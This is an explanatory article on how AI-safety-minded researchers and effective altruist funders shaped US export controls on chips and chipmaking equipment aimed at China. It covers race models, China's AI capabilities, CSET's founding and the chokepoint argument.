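# Effective altruists, AI safety researchers and US–China technology policy

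## What export controls are, and why AI safety researchers took them up

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Since 2018 the United States has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), officials acted out of concern about China's plans for a self-sufficient chip industry and its policy of using commercial technology for military purposes.

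A much smaller group took up the same subject for a different reason. They feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that rival states hurrying to build it would take too little care. From 2019, some of them advised the US government on export controls, and parts of their advice became policy. Others with the same fears thought the advice was a mistake.

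### Safety researchers and effective altruists

AI safety researchers are people who work on AI mainly because they fear it could cause a large-scale catastrophe. Some study how to keep AI systems under human control, while others study law, diplomacy or the chip trade. Many have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the ideas of effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money and comfort to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill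 and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

Effective altruists took up AI as a global catastrophic risk, a category that is now one of the movement's main causes, alongside global poverty and factory-farmed animals. The argument for working on these risks draws on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, so that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. The rationalists, a related community that shares many members with EA according to The Standard, also encouraged the concern with AI. They gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people might kill everyone.

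Outsiders often treat all these people as one group, which Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects to in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He says AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but global health and development has for years received much more money. Robinson has an interest in defending the movement, but Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of EA's best-known donors, supports his point in their case, as the largest share of their giving went to causes such as malaria prevention and clean water.

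It is hard to say who is an effective altruist, even among prominent people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not one. But he has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there. EA has no leader or spokesperson who could settle whether Amodei is an effective altruist. Any estimate of how much "effective altruists" influenced a policy therefore depends a good deal on who is counted as one.

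### Who pays

The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Karnofsky co-founded it, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Forbes India reports that the couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025, and had about $21 billion left in Moskovitz's fortune and their foundation, Good Ventures.

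Their AI giving began about 2015 with $1 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. By November 2025 that stake was worth an estimated $500 million. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly, Tuna says, to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Such a perception was understandable, because the couple were funding advocacy on AI policy while owning part of a company that AI policy affects.

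Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the public face of EA and an early investor in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in 2022, a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud, and the movement took years to recover.

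Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times the total Coefficient Giving has ever granted. The amount actually given will depend on the company's value and on whether the co-founders keep their pledges. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

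### How an advanced chip is made

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, is their best-known designer but does not manufacture them. The Washington research centre CSET (2021) divides production into three segments: design, manufacturing, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Each segment relies on suppliers of machines, materials and software.

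Designers lay out the circuit with specialised software, often using ready-made blocks licensed from other firms (called core intellectual property). They send the finished design to a factory, or "fab". The best-known fab operator is the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs. The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer. A second coats it with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto that layer. Etching tools then carve the pattern into the material underneath and clean away the waste. The fab repeats these steps, layer by layer, until the circuit is complete. Another plant cuts the wafer into chips and packages them. It usually packages AI processors together with stacks of very fast memory.

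For most of these steps, a fab can choose from two or three suppliers worldwide, and sometimes there is only one. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin collected market shares from industry data from about 2021.

| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Lays out the circuit | US firms, 96% |
| Core intellectual property | Ready-made circuit blocks | US 52%, UK 43% |
| Plasma deposition tools | Add thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
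| Resist processing tools | Apply the light-sensitive layer | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
| Extreme ultraviolet scanners | Print the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands), all |
| Immersion scanners, an older type | Print slightly coarser patterns | ASML, about 91%; Nikon (Japan), 9% |
| Conductor etching tools | Carve the pattern | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 84% |

The extreme ultraviolet scanner shows why so few firms stay in the business. It is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million. Most of ASML's machines go to three customers: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A newcomer would have to match decades of engineering to compete for a handful of buyers, who would take a large risk by switching.

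A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that a refused buyer cannot soon find another. A high market share alone does not create one. Lin points out that Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but these machines are fairly simple and several other countries, including China, already make some. American dominance in design software is also weaker than it looks, because software is easier to move and use than a machine. Buyers can sometimes work around a chokepoint, too. The Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly used the older type of scanner to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones, without any extreme ultraviolet machine.

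Governments can therefore restrict finished chips or the equipment used to make them. Chip controls limit the computing power a country can have now. Controls on equipment take longer to have an effect, because they limit the country's ability to make its own chips later.

### How a US export control works

Peacetime controls of this kind go back to 1949, when Congress passed the Export Control Act and the United States began coordinating embargo lists against the Soviet bloc with its European allies. The current legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The State Department licenses weapons exports, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications and include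 chips and chipmaking tools.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items, defined by technical specification, that may need a licence for export to certain countries. It can also restrict sales to buyers on its Entity List, which covers firms and people it reasonably believes to be acting, or likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025) describes two further tools. BIS can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if the buyer will use it for a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips. It can also restrict what American citizens and companies do, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese fab even when no American product is supplied.

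Export controls based on lists of buyers can miss businesses that listed companies sell or own. In 2020 Huawei, which BIS had listed the year before, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese state. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could buy American technology again. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule covering any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. It soon suspended the rule, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce with China is also due to end.

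A licence requirement allows exports that officials approve, so much depends on the standard they use to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from the stricter standard to the looser one for sales to China, though they still need a licence. An independent American laboratory must test the goods, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its American customers have received. BIS can make such changes without prior notice or public comment, which gives a small number of officials a lot of discretion. This is one reason why a few well-placed advisers could hope to influence policy.

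American export controls can also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In 2020 BIS applied a broad version of these rules to Huawei. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a wafer maker outside the United States that uses covered American equipment, and knows that Huawei is party to the deal, needs an American licence to ship the wafer even to the company that will finish the chip. Nearly every advanced fab has American deposition and etching tools, so few could avoid the rule. In June 2026 BIS (2026) announced a $36 million penalty against the German company Bosch, which had shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software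 to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence.

Even so, the United States cannot run the whole system alone. The only maker of extreme ultraviolet scanners is Dutch, and Allen and Goldston find that allied governments often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. Those governments can generally restrict advanced chips and equipment, but they must be willing to do so.

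Chinese companies can also get around export controls by renting access to chips in a third country's data centres. For years, the rules dealt mainly with shipping the hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes BIS's November 2026 rule, which aims to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. By the rule's measure, fewer than 600 chips at the top of the H200's class would reach that amount.

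### Why safety researchers took an interest, and what they wanted

People who fear advanced AI and want governments to act on it have few policies to choose from. Ideas spread through published papers, and software is easy to copy. But chips and the machines that make them are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, so a government can count them and withhold them. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* laid out options for such controls, from controlling lithography alone to controlling every equipment chokepoint. In October 2022 the United States restricted both advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

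What the lever is for is a separate question, and on this people who fear AI have held three broad positions.

Some supporters of export controls want to preserve the US lead over China in AI. Many officials want this for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Chris McGuire, a former official, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that controls on chips and equipment were among the strongest tools for keeping American leadership in AI. The safety argument is that a large lead lets a developer stop to test and repair a system without losing first place, which a lead of a few weeks does not. This helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and it may prefer to use it to get further ahead.

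Others want to restrain both countries because they think the danger comes from the speed of development, whichever country is doing it. Deliberate slowing is often called pacing, which means holding back the most advanced work so that safety research and oversight can keep up. Amodei argued in September 2026 that the mounting risks of AI warranted a slowdown. But a country that slows down alone gives up its lead, so restraint needs either an agreement or a way for each side to check on the other.

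The remaining position is to cooperate with China, through official talks between governments (Track 1) or unofficial talks between experts (Track 2). The aims range from shared safety research to a treaty. Tuna comes close to this position when she says that managing the risks requires "coordination across companies and across countries", though she does not name China. Sceptics doubt that the Chinese government shares their fears about AI or would keep an agreement, and they worry that technical exchange would help China catch up.

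One person can hold more than one of these views. Someone can coherently want a lead in order to negotiate from strength. Chip controls can serve that plan as well as they serve the aims of China hawks, who want to confront or contain China on geopolitical grounds and may have no opinion about AI risk.

Export controls that slow China's AI development may also convince its leaders that they are in a race. Leaders who had seen advanced AI as one promising industry among several could reasonably infer from an American embargo that Washington thinks it decisive, and respond with more money and less caution. That would feed the dynamic safety researchers most want to avoid, in which each developer cuts safety work so as not to fall behind. The evidence for this effect is thinner than either side tends to admit. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip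 Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly sped up China's effort to make its own chips. But that effort had been national policy since 2014, and a government may want a secure supply of chips without believing in a race to build superhuman AI. Judging the policy requires knowing how much time the controls gain and how much extra haste they cause, and nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without them.

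## 2013–2018: early models of an AI race, and caution in speaking about China

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of a race to build AI. The paper came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's survival. Shulman was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper does not mention China, and its competing "teams" could be companies or countries. When FHI researchers turned to international politics a few years later, they cited this model on the dangers of a race.

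### How the race model works

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels if another team wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

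The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The easiest case to follow has two teams that know each other's capability. The leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses a safety level s.

If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − e)s. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Success of its own is worth 1, so overtaking has an expected payoff of about s − Δ. The laggard gains by overtaking only if

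s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of at most Δ/e, or with complete safety if Δ/e is at least 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and apply it to any number of teams by measuring Δ between the best two.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.6, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing from a rival's success, so it will accept any chance of winning, however small. The leader has to leave it no chance, which limits the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

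In the formula, either a larger lead or lower enmity makes the race safer. This gives an argument for each of two positions that safety researchers later took on China, preserving a lead and cooperating. But a policy could easily increase both the lead and enmity. If export controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues favoured reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also proposed steering research towards kinds of AI where a team gains little by skipping precautions.

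### More rivals and more information

The size of the lead depends partly on luck, so the paper also calculates the average risk across many possible races. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, but when μ is close to zero, teams can get ahead only by taking fewer precautions, and in equilibrium they take none.

Putting μ = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

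| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous mainly because it shrinks the lead. When μ, the importance of skill, is 1, the best team is ahead of the next by an average of a third with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8.

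The paper also finds, less intuitively, that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call such knowledge an information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information that does harm when it spreads. They thought that real AI developers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, since developers knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was.

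This is awkward for anyone who hopes for a treaty, because each party usually needs to see what the others are doing. The paper acknowledges that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, but its equations do not include agreements. If teams could bind themselves to a minimum level of safety, the game would be different, and they might well be better off with more information.

The model also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity towards one another, that none would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (which would require an e above 1), and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a system may need to be safe in some respects before it is useful, so a team that skimped on safety would not always get ahead. A reader also suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes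 could lower the risk considerably. Nobody has measured enmity or capability for the United States and China on the model's scale, so its percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Talk of a race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race was under way and asked how it would go. By 2017, a more immediate question was whether talking about a race could help start one. China's State Council had published a national AI plan that July, and journalists had begun writing about an AI arms race.

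Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that describing AI development as a race was dangerous in itself. They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. Talk of a race, like an embargo, can lead a rival to speed up. They also discussed how researchers could respond to these risks, and other ways of describing AI development that might encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

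A simple extension of the 2013 model shows how a mistaken belief could reduce safety. Suppose the leading team is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.8, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If alarming reports persuade it that its lead is only 0.1, it will cut safety to 0.125, even though its actual lead has not changed.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric about competition reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and China announced its ambition to lead. Better language could not have removed those incentives. It might have kept governments from adding to them, though it is hard to say how much difference that would have made.

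The argument also appealed to people who did not expect AI to escape human control. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who saw no need to fear a robot uprising, wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Later, technology companies promoted the race narrative in advertisements and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

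### How far ahead was China?

If exaggerated fears of a rival can do harm, describing that rival accurately is a kind of safety work. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at FHI who translated Chinese documents on AI policy, tried to do this in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He disputed four beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the government ran everything from the top, that China was winning, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety.

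To test the claim that China was winning, he built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability. It gives equal weight to four drivers of AI development, each scored as a percentage of the world total.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
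| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of companies; investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Ding rated China at about half the American level overall, ahead only in data. Some people, including Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, thought data would matter most. Ding calculated that for China to draw level, data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers. His figures imply a ratio of about 5.2.

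Ding called the index a first attempt, and it has obvious weaknesses. The number of phone users is a poor measure of the quality of a country's data, and his figures do not capture exceptional researchers. Some of the figures were also several years old, and the field was moving quickly. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, for example, rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when it exceeded the American share. The index was good evidence that China had not overtaken the United States by early 2018, but much weaker evidence about where China would be in five years.

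Ding's section on hardware identified the weakness that American policy later targeted. China had 4% of the world market in semiconductor production in 2015, compared with 50% for the United States, and its factories met less than 13% of its own demand for integrated circuits. It depended especially on foreign companies for graphics processors, the chips best suited to training AI. Ding thought China might take a long time to catch up in hardware, if it ever did. He described the weakness as a limit on China's progress and did not propose exploiting it.

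Ding found that ministries, local governments, universities and private companies all pursued their own interests under the central government's guidance. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared. It is therefore misleading to treat China as one of the model's teams, with a single level of enmity and a single decision about safety. The same applies to the United States, where several companies were competing.

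The evidence of Chinese interest in AI safety was mixed. A 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a Chinese government institute discussed a set of AI safety principles in detail and called for "strong regulations", but other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. Contact with Western safety researchers was slight. Only one of more than 150 participants at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI worked at a Chinese institution. Ding had shown that there were Chinese experts with whom Western researchers could discuss safety, but not that the Chinese government would slow down for the sake of safety.

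MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* later cited Ding's view that anxiety about China's plans "may be overblown". It noted that he had also given his assessment to a US congressional commission on trade and security with China.

### Does a lead make anyone safer?

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI, wanted researchers to study the politics of a race more systematically. He told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, that his group had almost a dozen members (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out the questions he thought researchers should work on. He addressed them to people who give priority to extreme risks, including many effective altruists. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Helen Toner, who had advised Ding on several points, for their input.

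Dafoe defined a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead of others, and warned that competitors might give up transparency and accountability as well as safety. He thought it plausible that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as in the 2013 model, but asked whether this held in general. In a footnote, he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If AI development resembles that model, lengthening a lead could increase the danger.

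The agenda also contains an early version of the reasoning behind chip controls, four years before those of October 2022. Dafoe wrote that if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous, it would "arguably be preferable" for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. He asked how one might close off AI research or "assets (like compute)", meaning computing power, but he treated this as a question with downsides to weigh. He also called it imperative to look for ways to avoid or end a race through norms, treaties or new institutions. He thought cooperation was more likely when both sides saw a strong interest in it and already trusted each other, and the United States and China arguably met neither condition in 2018.

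Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had a different objection to relying on a lead. His report *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed the American military's effort to stay technologically ahead of every potential opponent. Danzig accepted that there were strong reasons for this effort, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security.

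Danzig argued that militaries justify superiority mainly by its power to deter deliberate attacks, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, sabotaged systems or unexpected interactions between complicated machines. Other countries also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does, and he expected many of them to spend less on safety than the United States. American advances therefore lead to more dangerous systems in other countries. An engineered pathogen or faulty AI system released by accident abroad could harm Americans as badly as one released at home.

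This conflicts with the 2013 model, in which only the winner's precautions matter because the first powerful AI settles the outcome. Danzig was thinking of a world in which many countries go on using dangerous technologies, so the careless ones remain a threat after another country has won. Which view is more accurate depends on whether the first country to build very advanced AI could stop the others or make their systems harmless. If it could do neither, its extra time for safety would protect people only from its own AI.

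Danzig also doubted that keeping a person in charge of each decision would prevent accidents. In Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence", and that the people who make such mistakes are often clever, but the systems are too complex and opaque for them to understand fully. He wanted the military to prepare for accidents and design systems that recover well from failure. His most difficult recommendation was that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own technology, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties.

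In its summary of Danzig's case, CNAS offered little hard evidence for how large these risks were and conceded that nobody can estimate them reliably. Danzig argued from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks. That experience gives reason to expect accidents, but it does not establish that slowing American development would reduce them, since rivals might continue anyway.

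### Why some people avoided the subject in public

Some AI safety researchers worried that warning governments about AI could start the race they wanted to prevent. A warning that AI could destroy humanity also implies that it could be decisive in war, and officials might remember only the second point. These researchers therefore thought it wiser to say little about AI and national security, and even less about China.

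A precedent from physics worried them. In 1939 Leo Szilard, afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. The United States went on to build the bomb, while the German project never came close. Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew, but his warning helped to launch an arms programme. Dafoe asked in his agenda whether an "Einstein-Szilard letter" to national leaders might set off or escalate an AI race.

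How many people kept quiet for this reason is hard to know, since people who decide not to publish rarely explain why. The fear itself is documented in Dafoe's question and in Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. The 2013 model offers only limited support for silence. In the model, knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk, but the teams already know that AI is worth racing for. The model does not cover a different information hazard, that of telling a government this for the first time.

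Ding's report contains evidence on both sides. He found that Chinese officials paid close attention to American AI strategy and used it as a reference point for their own, so an alarming speech in Washington might well have had consequences in Beijing. But he also reported that the shock for Chinese officials had come from a public match of the board game Go, which safety researchers could not have prevented by speaking more carefully. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Two professors who advised on China's AI plan called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

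Robert Work, a former Deputy Defense Secretary, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, were already urging Washington to answer China's plan with a strategy of its own. Even a National Security Council memo on mobile networks mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles". As more people with other priorities took up the subject, effective altruists and AI safety researchers had less reason to stay silent. Their silence could no longer keep AI off the agenda, and it left officials to hear mostly from people who wanted to develop AI faster.

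Open Philanthropy took a more active approach. Its analyst Luke Muehlhauser, whom both Ding and Dafoe had thanked for help with their work, cited Danzig's report as one reason to worry about AI. He told Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* that his organisation had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found CSET at Georgetown University to supply that advice.

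## 2019–2021: a research centre in Washington and the case for controlling chipmaking equipment

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opened in early 2019 under Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had worked for many years in global health. In explaining its grant to CSET, Open Philanthropy described him as credible to defence and intelligence officials, unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and interested in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible".

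Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Most of the other founding staff came from national security. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and others had worked at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

Open Philanthropy expected governments to intervene in AI more often as the technology advanced, and wanted them to have good advice when they did. It agreed with Danzig that security officials often put too much weight on technological superiority. It feared accidents, arms races, and crises in which a country strikes first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. It thought pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make these dangers much worse.

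Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the grant. People understood advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not yet be possible. CSET might also draw enough attention to AI and security to bring on regulation too early, which could do harm. The case for the grant depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Matheny left for the Biden White House in March 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), but the funding continued. Good Ventures lists a further $8 million from January 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. With the founding grant, the total is about $102 million. The Washington Examiner gives $97 million for 2019–2021. This equals the founding grant plus the $42 million increase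 that CSET announced in August 2021, so the newspaper probably left out the January grant.

On either figure, CSET depended on one donor for nearly all its early money. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals. The later grants were for general support, which leaves researchers free to choose their subjects. A donor can still shape a think tank by choosing whom to back, as Open Philanthropy did with Matheny. But Open Philanthropy's explanation of the founding grant does not mention export controls, which is some evidence, though not strong, that the idea for them came from CSET's staff.

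### Which parts of AI to control

The US government was already considering controls on AI exports when CSET's researchers joined the debate over what to control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, and that November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that AI might be among them. Flynn (2020) reviewed the options in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*.

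| Item | Flynn's advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, most datasets | No new controls | Much of it is free online, and controls would hurt American research |
| Software, trained algorithms and data for sensitive uses | Rely on existing types of control | Current rules already cover them |
| Chipmaking equipment | Strict controls, as a high priority | A few firms in allied democracies make it, and it is hard to copy or smuggle |
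| AI chips | Restrict only particular users and uses for now | Wider controls would push China to make its own |

Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, where engineers make specialised tools. Companies such as Google and Facebook give this software away because outside developers improve it for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. These companies want their software to spread, so they have no reason to help the government contain it.

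Controls on software could also do damage inside the United States. American law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague as an export, even if both work in California. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and Flynn expected such rules to drive some of the best researchers elsewhere.

This advice was consistent with Open Philanthropy's worry about premature regulation, since it left AI research largely alone and restricted a much earlier stage of the supply chain. Flynn's categories are now less useful, because he assumed that a trained system could do only one narrow task and that anything general-purpose would therefore be untrained and usually free. The large language models that companies now sell are both trained and general-purpose, and many developers guard them closely. His advice on software gives little guidance on whether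 to control them.

### The chokepoint argument

Two months before Flynn, Khan (2019) had explained in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* why the machines mattered. Training a leading AI system could cost tens of millions of dollars even on specialised chips, and orders of magnitude more on less advanced ones, so a country that could neither make nor buy the specialised chips would struggle to compete.

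The industry labels each generation of chipmaking with a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers are newer. In 2019, factories typically made leading AI chips at 16 nm or below. Only ASML and Nikon sold the lithography machines needed for mass production at 45 nm or below. Khan called these machines the main chokepoint and the tools for deposition, etching and process control (checking the chips during manufacture) secondary ones. He argued that without any of this equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make chips at 90 nm at best.

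He did not try to stop 90 nm production as well, partly because a Chinese company, SMEE, was already developing a 90 nm lithography machine, and a foreign ban at that level could have won it customers. Chips that old are also so slow at AI work that preventing China from making them would bring little security benefit.

Flynn put the American share of the world equipment market at 47%, with Japan at 30% and the Netherlands at 17%, so the policy needed allied governments to take part, above all for lithography. Khan suggested that if the Dutch government refused, the United States and Japan could withhold other types of equipment in which their companies were dominant.

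An American ban alone might not work for long, even on machines in which American companies lead. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had mostly stayed out of these markets because developing a rival machine would cost billions and win few customers. An American ban would give them many potential customers and no American competition. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

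Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. According to CSET's analysis and the experts it consulted, China mainly lacked practical know-how, which engineers acquire by doing the work, rather than money or blueprints. Khan called the analysis preliminary and said it was unclear how long a concerted Chinese effort would take.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, noted that China made only about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment. This supports the case for controls less than it seems to, because they also reported that China's national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017, compared with $8.3 billion on factories. China had hardly tried to build its own equipment industry, and a ban would give it a strong reason to try.

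Events since then have tested only part of Khan's argument. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the controls have kept extreme ultraviolet scanners out of China, and that Huawei makes only a small fraction as many chips as the United States and its partners. But Chinese chipmakers are still getting the older immersion scanners, which Khan also wanted to withhold. His prediction that China would fall back to 90 nm chips assumed it could get neither type of scanner.

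### Who would pay for it

Khan listed several possible drawbacks of controls. Toolmakers would lose sales, at least at first, and Khan found that the six leading equipment makers earned between 15% and 30% of their revenue in China. They might also move operations to countries with looser rules, as some satellite companies had done, and China might retaliate.

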